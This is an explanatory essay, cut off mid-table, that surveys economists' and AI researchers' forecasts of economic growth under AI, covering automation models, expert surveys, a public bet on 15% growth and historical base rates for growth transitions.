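People who work on AI have seen much faster change than most economists have. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that others underestimate this change. It notes that people tend to expect linear change, and suggests that AI may be another case in which they fail to understand exponential growth. It cites a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months, more than tripling each year. If that trend continued, AI would be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, though the paper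 adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

The warning about straight lines is fair, but even a correct compound calculation magnifies any mistake in the assumed rate. If each doubling took ten months instead of seven, the same extrapolation would give a factor of about 400 instead of 5,000. Someone who compounds correctly can still be badly wrong if they assume the pace of the past few years will continue indefinitely.

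Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, criticize the best-known evidence for an exponential trend, a report by the AI evaluation group METR. They fit the data with an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, bends at its midpoint and then levels off. METR had placed the bend far in the future when using such curves, but in Ge and colleagues' fit it had already passed. Early on, an S-shaped curve is nearly impossible to tell apart from an exponential one. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the percentage growth rate is still 90% of its original value when the total has reached a tenth of its ceiling.

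Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. AI systems have improved a great deal since their paper appeared in February 2026, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This counts against the idea that progress had already passed its midpoint, but it does not show when progress will start to slow.

It is also unclear whether working amid fast change makes people expect more of it. People who already believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to choose to work on it, so AI researchers might expect fast change even if their experience had no effect on them. Surveys that followed the same people from before they entered the field could separate the two explanations.

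Even if people judge AI progress accurately from experience, their experience is of one technology and not of the whole economy. People who built computers in the late twentieth century also saw very fast change in their field, but the growth of American incomes did not speed up with it.

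## What economists and AI researchers forecast for growth under AI

Nearly everyone who forecasts AI's economic effects expects it to raise growth, but estimates range from almost no increase to an economy that doubles every year. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). At the high end, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has told people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026).

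AI could raise growth mainly by doing work that now requires scarce labour and by doing the research that makes all work more productive.

### When machines replace workers

In Solow's model, growth from investment fades because workers are scarce. If machines could also do workers' jobs, a firm could expand by adding machines alone, and each addition would be as useful as the last. Moll and Imas note that a textbook model can then produce a growth explosion from assumptions that look harmless.

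Even full automation doesn't imply any particular growth rate. Growth would depend on how much the machines produce, how much of that their owners reinvest, and how quickly the machines wear out. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $50 of goods a year without any workers, the owners reinvest half of that, and $5 worth of machines wears out each year. The stock of machines, and output with it, then grows by 20% a year. If the machines produced only $20 of goods and nothing else changed, growth would be 5%.

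*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) contrasts a future of accelerating growth with one of "business as usual". Jones expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two, because an economy, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest link. As long as machines can do only some tasks, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest.

Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which shows how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set it at 0.5, although published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. To see what this implies, imagine an economy in which only labour is scarce. Machines take over a share f of all tasks at no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.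 Output is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this is 1 / (1 − f)². The table shows the results.

| Share of tasks machines take over | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year if it takes 20 years | Extra growth per year if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 3.6% | 15% |
| 50% | 4 | 7.2% | 32% |
| 90% | 100 | 26% | 151% |

Real gains from the same amount of automation would be smaller at first, because machines cost money and an accountant needs time to retrain as a nurse. The extra growth also ends when machines stop taking over new tasks. Much of the dispute about AI concerns the difference between the last two columns. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago with machines like the spinning jenny.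 Growth at the frontier stayed near 2% for most of that time, which is consistent with machines taking over new tasks slowly. Jones thinks that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but that this could take decades.

### When machines replace researchers

Frontier AI companies have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This could revive the feedback loop between output and ideas, with computers taking the place of a growing population.

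In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the same four economists work out when this would make growth speed up. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also funds more research, but new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if the two feedback loops together outweigh this growing difficulty.

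An invented example shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, so each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the research that the same computers can do. If the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long. But suppose the better software also earns enough money to buy 60% more computers. Research then rises 3.2-fold instead of twofold, and the next doubling takes only 94% as long as the last. If the pattern continues, each later doubling is shorter still, though neither loop alone would have been strong enough to speed up progress.

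Davidson and colleagues call any growth that is faster than exponential "explosive", even if it is still slow, so their use of the word does not refer to the 30% threshold. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, they automate all software research and 5% of research in other fields, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Tasks that machines cannot yet do don't prevent this, as long as automation spreads to them fast enough. Like the long historical curves, the simulation shows what would happen if a trend continued, but gives little evidence about whether it will.

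The research organisation Forethought estimates the chance that each feedback loop alone would keep AI progress accelerating once AI research is automated. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, it puts the chance at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements about AI progress, which could accelerate for some time without much effect on the rest of the economy.

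Automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times faster. If computing power matters that much, adding a million AI researchers who share the same machines would speed up the work far less than proportionally. The big cloud companies also use most of their computing power to serve customers. The economic loop could eventually pay for more computing power, but only as fast as companies can build chip factories and power plants.

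Both mechanisms could operate at once. According to Karger and colleagues, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines do both production and research, and in which growth can become faster than exponential.

### What different groups expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed experts and the general public about the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists 69 academic economists, 52 AI experts (employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers), 38 superforecasters (forecasters with an excellent track record) and 401 members of the public.

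The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The gap between AI insiders and economists therefore largely disappears among people who were asked to take part. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts that people chose to publish, and in those the two groups are far apart, perhaps because people with dramatic expectations are more likely to write them up.

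The survey also asked what would happen under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and can write a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

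On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, for a combined 61%. The combined figure was 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, so these probabilities may be out of date.

Even if the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Experts across all the specialist groups expected about 4%. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001, so these forecasts are high by recent standards but well within past experience. They are also very uncertain, with economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 running from 1.0% to 7.0%.

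The 3.5% figure seems surprisingly low for a world in which machines can do most jobs at no greater cost than people. In the simplified economy above, machines that took over only half of all tasks within 20 years would add about 7% a year. But the survey told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. Economists also pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, slow construction of power plants, or people leaving work altogether. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, which is the kind of historical argument this dispute is about.

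The forecasters with the highest growth estimates mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Most of the economists who discussed research also thought this was the most likely route to much faster growth.

A later result suggests that expectations have not changed much. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* reported a Forecasting Research Institute finding that roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would still resemble that of 2026 when 2030 ended. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that U.S. GDP could instead reach $44 trillion by then, which is close to the most extreme scenario Anthropic's economists had published a month earlier.

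### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, estimate American growth under certain assumptions about AI, but attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The most important assumptions are the share of tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it improves each one, and whether it replaces workers or assists them.

The gain in output is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI could help with, times the share of those cases in which people use it, times the cost saving when they do. If AI could help with 40% of the work, people used it in a quarter of those cases, and it cut costs by 30%, output would rise by about 3%. If they used it in three-quarters of those cases, output would rise by about 9%, even if the technology did not improve.

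| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | Growth by 2030 | Effect on mental work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Less than half a point above normal | Little change |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | About twice the normal rate | Employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 15% a year | Nearly one in five workers unemployed |

In the modest scenario, people use AI for only 4% of tasks in 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) gives the growth rate for the substantial scenario. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* describes that scenario as one in which AI can do half of all knowledge-work tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI actually does almost half of today's mental work, and workers' share of national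 income falls from 60% to 45%.

Almost all of the extreme scenario's growth comes from machines replacing workers. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, and faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. This contrasts sharply with the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, although Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers. In the Anthropic model, physical tasks slow research, and new ideas accumulate too slowly to matter much within four years. Korinek and colleagues say they omit some important feedback between research and automation, so they probably underestimate its effect.

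The 15% growth rate also applies to a period when machines take over a great deal of work very quickly. The model stops in 2030, so it does not show whether growth would stay that high afterward. For that to happen, AI would have to keep taking over new kinds of work, including physical work, or research would have to contribute much more to growth.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. With the median answers, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario, in which growth roughly doubles. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public about growth directly, the median forecast was only 2.5%. The two surveys used different people and questions, but the gap suggests that forecasts depend partly on whether people estimate growth itself or its causes.

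### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding and will continue to, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. A more reasonable baseline, in their view, is 4% to 5%, roughly twice the current rate. Economists who doubt the boldest forecasts may therefore still expect a large change. Gad Levanon, another economist, forecasts average growth of 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession.

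Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters estimate how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. If output doubles by then, growth will have averaged 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, output would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Many people who find 15% growth plausible might hesitate over a hundredfold increase. But someone who applied this test in 1800 would also have found the next two centuries of growth hard to believe.

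They argue that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold at the same time.

For growth to surge, automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. The research group Epoch AI argues that automation need not reach everything. In the model in its *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70%. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared so far. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. But 30% is much higher than the 4% in Anthropic's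 modest scenario, and many people can use a tool without automating much of their work.

People would also have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Suppose they start by spending half their money on machine-made goods and half on services that need people, and σ is again 0.5. At first, doubling the efficiency of making the goods raises total output by 37%. Once that efficiency has risen 100-fold, the goods are so cheap that they account for only 9% of spending, and another doubling raises total output by less than 6%. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

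Moll and Imas expect some work to resist automation for a long time, including "messy jobs" that combine many kinds of tasks. An interview in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach* gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would make them redundant. Computers became very good at reading scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job, and demand for radiologists has never been higher. Some services may also need people because customers want to deal with a person, and others need scarce physical inputs.

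The best reply is that a bottleneck limits growth only until machines can do that work too. In the earlier table, raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 90% raises the possible gain from fourfold to a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. But the reply doesn't cover services for which people insist on a human, and Epoch's model doesn't settle that case either. A comment on the LessWrong post *On not feeling the AGI* points out that the model effectively has only one consumer good, so spending can never shift away from what machines make.

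A boom also needs customers and investors. If AI displaces many workers, they will have less to spend, and firms that expect weak sales may not build the machines. But all the income from extra output goes to somebody, and the owners of machines can spend or invest it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely, so the assumption of sufficient demand seems one of the easier ones to meet.

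Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use AI companies' investment to infer what the companies expect. In their model, average growth rises from 2% to 7%, according to Windfall Trust's summary, *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. Windfall Trust cautions that the model assumes the companies' expectations are accurate. The spending answers part of the doubt about investment because it shows that the companies are willing to bet on a boom, but they could be wrong about the outcome.

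For a boom to happen, AI-driven cyber attacks must not destroy too much value. Jones, too, lists such attacks among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. On arithmetic alone, one attack would do little to stop a boom. An economy on course to grow by 15% could lose a tenth of its output and still end the year 3.5% larger. Attacks would have to recur every year, or frighten firms away from using AI, to keep growth low for long.

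Finally, Moll and Imas say that AI must make technology advance explosively by automating research. Davidson and colleagues show how that could happen. But Korinek and colleagues reach 15% growth by 2030 with almost no help from faster research, so this condition does not seem necessary for a few years of double-digit growth. It matters much more for whether such growth could last. The conditions on the list therefore do not all have to hold, although the extreme scenario still requires very fast automation and plenty of investment.

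Many AI researchers expect faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Douglas, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could bring growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30% or more. Moll and Imas's main explanation is that people inside AI companies see spectacular change around them and assume the rest of the economy will change as fast. They also suggest wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant mathematics.

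The explanation is plausible for software engineers, whose work AI has already transformed. But the Forecasting Research Institute's survey included employees of AI companies, and their median forecast was 2.5%, the same as everyone else's, so working amid fast change evidently does not make most people expect explosive growth. Economists could also be generalising from their surroundings, since they have spent their careers in economies that grow by about 2%. The two sides don't divide neatly by employer either, since Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and Jones joined Anthropic as an employee in June 2026.

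### A bet on 15% growth

Moll has also bet money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen also bet on fast growth, staking $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, the bet favours the fast-growth side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

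The rules compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so that a recovery from recession does not count. If output per person fell by 10% and then rebounded by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak. The population figure includes only people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as a quarter qualifies. If none does, the fast-growth side loses when the government publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034.

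EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported that by November the stakes had grown, and Moll would pay $80,000 after a loss and receive $20,000 after a win. Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and Robin Hanson supported Moll's. Hanson's model predicts a sudden jump to much faster growth, but he has always considered its timing unreliable.

The bet tests whether an extraordinary boom arrives by 2033, so Moll could win even if AI raised growth far more than he expects. Growth of 12% a year would astonish nearly every economist and contradict Moll and Imas's forecast, but Moll would still win. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 15% growth in total output, would fall slightly short in 2030 because the population is growing too. The fast-growth side could still win in that scenario if growth kept rising over the next three years.

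Elon Musk, who had endorsed Douglas's post about doublings, made a shorter-term forecast that will be easier to check. In September 2026 he guessed that AI would raise American growth from about 2% to about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). If he is right, growth will reach Moll and Imas's baseline years before most economists expect.

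### What "normal technology" means

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on how people and institutions adopt it. They reject the idea that AI is a new kind of intelligent being that will escape those limits. Their definition of "normal" includes electricity, the internet and the changes of the Industrial Revolution, so the title does not imply that AI will matter little.

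On their account, a new method affects the economy only after several slow steps. Developers have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged their factories to give each machine its own motor. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

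Jones uses "normal technology" as another name for the business-as-usual scenario, but Narayanan and Kapoor's definition also allows for much faster growth. Electricity made no lasting difference to American growth, whereas industrialization raised growth far above its previous level over more than a century. If AI is normal in the way that industrialization was, growth could eventually settle at a much higher rate. Narayanan and Kapoor do rule out a transformation within a few years.

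The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more pessimistic about growth itself. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he notes that output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth slowed again. He thinks we would be lucky if AI matched even that short burst, because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Like Moll and Imas, he does not base his view on the technology being weak.

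### Disagreements about AI and about the economy

People who agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 can still forecast very different growth. Karger and colleagues therefore compared forecasts made under the same AI scenario. Most of the disagreement among experts about long-run growth remained. It came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. This contradicts Cunningham, who had argued that the main disagreement was about the pace of AI progress. People also differed more within each group than the groups differed from one another.

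The arguments above divide similarly, into questions about what AI can do and questions about how its capabilities become output. Laboratories can test whether AI can run research projects without people, control robots in unfamiliar places or do all of a radiologist's job. The second group covers how fast firms adopt AI, what people buy as goods get cheaper, whether companies keep investing and what governments forbid. Building a better AI model does not directly settle these questions, which is why Moll and Imas can be so optimistic about the technology and still expect growth of only 4% to 5%.

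Some disputes involve both economics and the technology's capabilities. If AI becomes capable enough to do messy jobs, a bottleneck that looked economic will turn out to have been a limit of the technology. Similarly, companies could adopt AI somewhat faster if it could learn their procedures by itself. Other limits, such as a shortage of land or a preference for human carers, would remain however capable AI became.

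Discussion has done little to narrow disagreements over growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. After the groups shared their arguments, with rewards for predicting each other's answers, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours studying one another's arguments, and their views still did not converge.

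The essay's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people reasonably stay close to the beliefs they started with. Its example is a growth model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which growth rises past 20% a year toward infinity under some assumptions about AI and continues much as before under others. The model can show which assumptions matter, but the forecaster still has to choose between them.

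## How much the past should change a judgement about AI and growth

When arguments fail to settle a dispute, people tend to stay close to what they already believed, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did. People's starting beliefs about growth come largely from history, and Halperin thinks they disagree because they start from different parts of it. The last 150 years suggest steady growth of 2% a year at the frontier, while the much longer record suggests that growth speeds up. People who prefer the long record often add that experts missed the earlier changes, so experts' doubts about the next one should be given little weight.

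### What a past mistake proves

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a sharp break in growth, then learns that most economists dismiss the idea. How much this should change the forecast depends on how well economists can tell true forecasts of a break from false ones. If they dismiss 99% of false forecasts but only 50% of true ones, the forecaster should lower the chance to about 5%. But if they also dismiss 95% of true ones, because real breaks sound absurd beforehand, the chance should fall only to about 9.6%.

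Past misjudgements suggest that economists would dismiss a true forecast closer to 95% of the time than 50%, so their doubts about AI should not lower the 10% estimate much. The misjudgements would justify raising the estimate above 10% only if economists dismissed true forecasts more often than false ones, and nobody has shown that they do. The original 10% has to come from other evidence. Even this lesson depends mainly on the Industrial Revolution, the only lasting break in growth for which written forecasts survive.

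Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't refute it. An economist who expects 2% growth only because growth has been about 2% throughout their life could still be right, though their confidence is little evidence of it. Someone who extended Denmark's growth rate of 1890 to 1916 purely out of habit would have been almost exactly right about 2010. If the economist also has reasons, such as the slow spread of earlier technologies, the strength of those reasons doesn't depend on who gives them.

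Each side can accuse the other of generalising from its own surroundings, as Moll and Imas accuse people at AI companies of doing. If both accusations are right, neither side's confidence should count for much, but each side still has to answer the other's evidence.

Past mistakes can also support the opposite lesson. An essay from the IMF (2025) argues that history should make us wary of extreme predictions about technology. It points out that if two centuries of new machines had caused ever-rising unemployment, only a small and shrinking share of workers would still have jobs. Since anyone can choose which errors to cite, a count of how often growth has changed is a better starting point.

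### Counting by centuries and by doublings

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and forecasters call that set of cases a reference class. Suppose farming and industry are the only two transitions to much faster growth, as in a three-phase history that Cold Takes describes. Both began within the last 12,000 years or so, which gives a base rate of two transitions in 120 centuries, or about 1.7% per century. At that rate, the chance of another transition in the 74 years to the end of 2100 is about 1.2%.

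Forecasters can also measure time by the growth of the economy. By Hanson's estimates, brought up to date, world output has doubled about 27 times in two million years. Two transitions in 27 doublings is 7.4% per doubling. If output grows by 2.5% a year, it will double about 2.6 more times by 2100, and the chance of at least one transition is

1 − (1 − 2/27)^2.6 ≈ 18%

This is 15 times the first answer, although both count the same two transitions. The table adds some other reasonable choices.

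| What the count uses | Rate | Chance of a transition by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two in two million years | 0.01% per century | 0.007% |
| One in 12,000 years | 0.8% per century | 0.6% |
| Two in 12,000 years | 1.7% per century | 1.2% |
| One in 15.5 doublings | 6.5% per doubling | 16% |
| Two in 27 doublings | 7.4% per doubling | 18% |
| Two in 15.5 doublings | 13% per doubling | 31% |

The 15.5 doublings are those since 10,000 BCE in Roodman's data. The rows with one transition leave out farming because a count that starts when farming began always includes it, which inflates the rate.

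There is a good argument against counting in years. If transitions were equally likely at any time in the last two million years, the chance that both would fall in the last 12,000 would be about 1 in 28,000. The transitions are spaced much more evenly when counted in doublings of the economy. Counting in doublings also makes sense if transitions depend on people inventing new ways to produce things, since a larger economy usually has more people to invent them. But it assumes that faster growth brings the next transition sooner, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

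Two events are also too few to measure a rate precisely. Under the usual statistical formula for rare events, the 95% range for the rate per doubling implies a 2% to 51% chance of another event by 2100.

The choice of reference class matters as much as how time is measured. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports that the Industrial Revolution appears almost perfectly on trend in a very crude analysis that plots world output against its doubling time. If that is right, a forecaster can't count the Industrial Revolution as a separate event and would have to extend the trend instead.

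Someone else might count great inventions. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all left frontier growth at about 2%. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, often used for small samples, estimates a chance by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first by the second. With no successes in five cases, it gives a sixth invention a one in seven (14%) chance of breaking the pattern. The rule never gives zero, however often the event has failed to happen, so it can overstate the chance when the sample is small.

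Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) uses the period after 1870 to answer a prediction that AI would raise American growth to over 20% within ten years. By about 1920, people lived in an entirely different world, with electricity, consumer goods and fast travel, but the post's author knew of no extreme growth figures in those fifty years.

These figures cover transitions of any size and speed, so none of them is the chance of explosive growth. The industrial transition took more than a century to reach full speed. A new transition could begin well before 2100 without raising growth anywhere near 30% by then.

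### Whether 120 steady years rule out a change

In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson compares two ways of projecting past growth forward. One assumes that income in the most advanced economies keeps growing at a steady 2% a year until 2100. The other uses total world output, whose growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the next about 500, which suggests that growth of 30% a year could be a few decades away.

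Davidson gives some weight to both the steady trend and the accelerating one. He trusts the steady trend more for the near future, because its data are recent and better, and gives the accelerating trend more weight over longer periods. He calls this the "ignorance story". Growth has risen a great deal before, and without a deeper understanding of why, it would be strange to rule out another rise. He argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough evidence to rule one out.

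Counting doublings of world output gives a rough idea of how much evidence the lack of a transition since 1900 provides. Output has doubled about five times since then. If each doubling had a 7.4% chance of bringing a transition, there would be a 68% chance of seeing none in five. Someone who in 1900 thought it equally likely that each doubling had this chance or that growth would never speed up again should now favour the second view by about 60% to 40%.

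Steady growth is much stronger evidence against precise versions of the accelerating trend. If the time needed for a tenfold rise in the growth rate had kept shrinking by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% by about the 1940s. Davidson's ignorance story avoids this failure because it includes no prediction of the size or timing of the next change.

Theory gives another reason not to treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy. Like Roodman, Davidson finds that most models that try to explain technical progress produce constant growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, a requirement economists call a knife-edge condition. He also discusses a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto that avoids this problem because new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly. But the model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population,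 which fits poorly with the concentration of many markets in a few large firms.

Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth, which supplied more and more researchers, ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century. If this explanation is right, income growth should slow too, and the ordinary forecast of 2% growth until 2100 is too high unless something makes up for the shortfall in researchers. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

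Experts have mostly expected neither. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert gave a 90% chance that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The organisers showed them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but told them nothing about the earlier acceleration or advanced AI. Davidson thinks a different introduction might have raised their estimates. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute partly tests this, because it described very capable AI in detail. The median economist still forecast growth of 3.5% under rapid AI progress, so a lack of prompting cannot explain most of the experts' caution.

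The ignorance story doesn't help predict when growth might change. Davidson considers the period up to 2100 because his employer wanted to know whether transformative AI might arrive this century, but the same reasoning would apply to 2200 or 2500. His argument about causes is more useful for timing. If AI restarted the feedback loop between output and ideas, the date would depend on when AI systems could replace workers and researchers and how quickly firms could build and use them. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain."

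### Why 2% growth cannot last forever

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that steady growth must end eventually, even if nothing has disturbed it so far. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.

The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky gets this limit from a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, assuming that it is all hydrogen, the lightest atom. Nobody could fetch more atoms from beyond the galaxy within 8,200 years, because even light would travel only 8,200 light-years. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy. Growth in energy use would reach a limit sooner. At 2.3% a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

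One objection is that output measures value, not the amount of material used. A better medicine may use no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky accepts that technology could conceivably support whole economies on a single atom, but says this would require a far greater transformation than any in history. He thinks people are much more likely to run out of new discoveries and resources.

The calculation shows that 2% growth is temporary, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion in particular. Karnofsky mentions that stagnation or collapse could also end it. Explosive growth would reach the limit much sooner. At 30% a year, the economy would be 10^70 times as large after about 610 years. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20.

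Karnofsky's calculation is also very weak evidence about this century. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending by 2100 would be 0.9%. At 2% a year, output in 2100 would be about 4.3 times what it is now, far below a limit set by the number of atoms. The calculation is a good argument against the view that 2% growth is permanent, but most economists who forecast 2% growth are looking only a few decades ahead.

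### How large the industrial speed-up was

Even if another transition is likely, the Industrial Revolution may be a poor precedent for one as large as some AI researchers expect. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, starts from the usual comparison. Between 1252 and 1652, output per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07% a year. That rate then rose roughly fifteenfold, to 1.02% by 1850, and stayed there until 1913. A tenfold rise from today's 2% to 20% might therefore not seem so strange. People who find it incredible are often told that they would have been just as incredulous in the 1700s, and wrong.

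Clancy thinks this comparison is misleading. Ten times the old average was only 0.7%, and single years with that much growth were already relatively common when the Industrial Revolution began. Today, years with ten times the world's long-run average growth are much rarer. Someone in 1700 would have seen many years of 1% growth, so to forecast that such growth would become normal, they only had to imagine familiar years happening more often.

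Clancy then measures the speed-up against the standard deviation of yearly growth, which is roughly how far a typical year is from the average. Suppose, for illustration, that this was 4 percentage points before industrialisation and is 2 points now. The rise from 0.07% to 1.02% was 0.95 points, or just under a quarter of the old standard deviation. A quarter of today's standard deviation is half a point, so an equivalent speed-up would raise growth from 2% to about 2.5%. Clancy's own estimates give about 2.8%.

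The fifteenfold figure is also very sensitive to the estimate of the old growth rate, because that rate was close to zero. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, divides the British record at 1700 and gets a much smaller increase. Halperin's figures, which run from pre-industrial to modern times, give a much larger one. The next table applies each increase to today's 2% growth rate, first by multiplying and then by adding the same number of percentage points.

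| Periods compared | Growth before | Growth after | Increase | 2% multiplied by the same factor | 2% plus the same points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1086–1700 and 1700–1870 | 0.13% | 0.48% | 3.7-fold | 7.4% | 2.35% |
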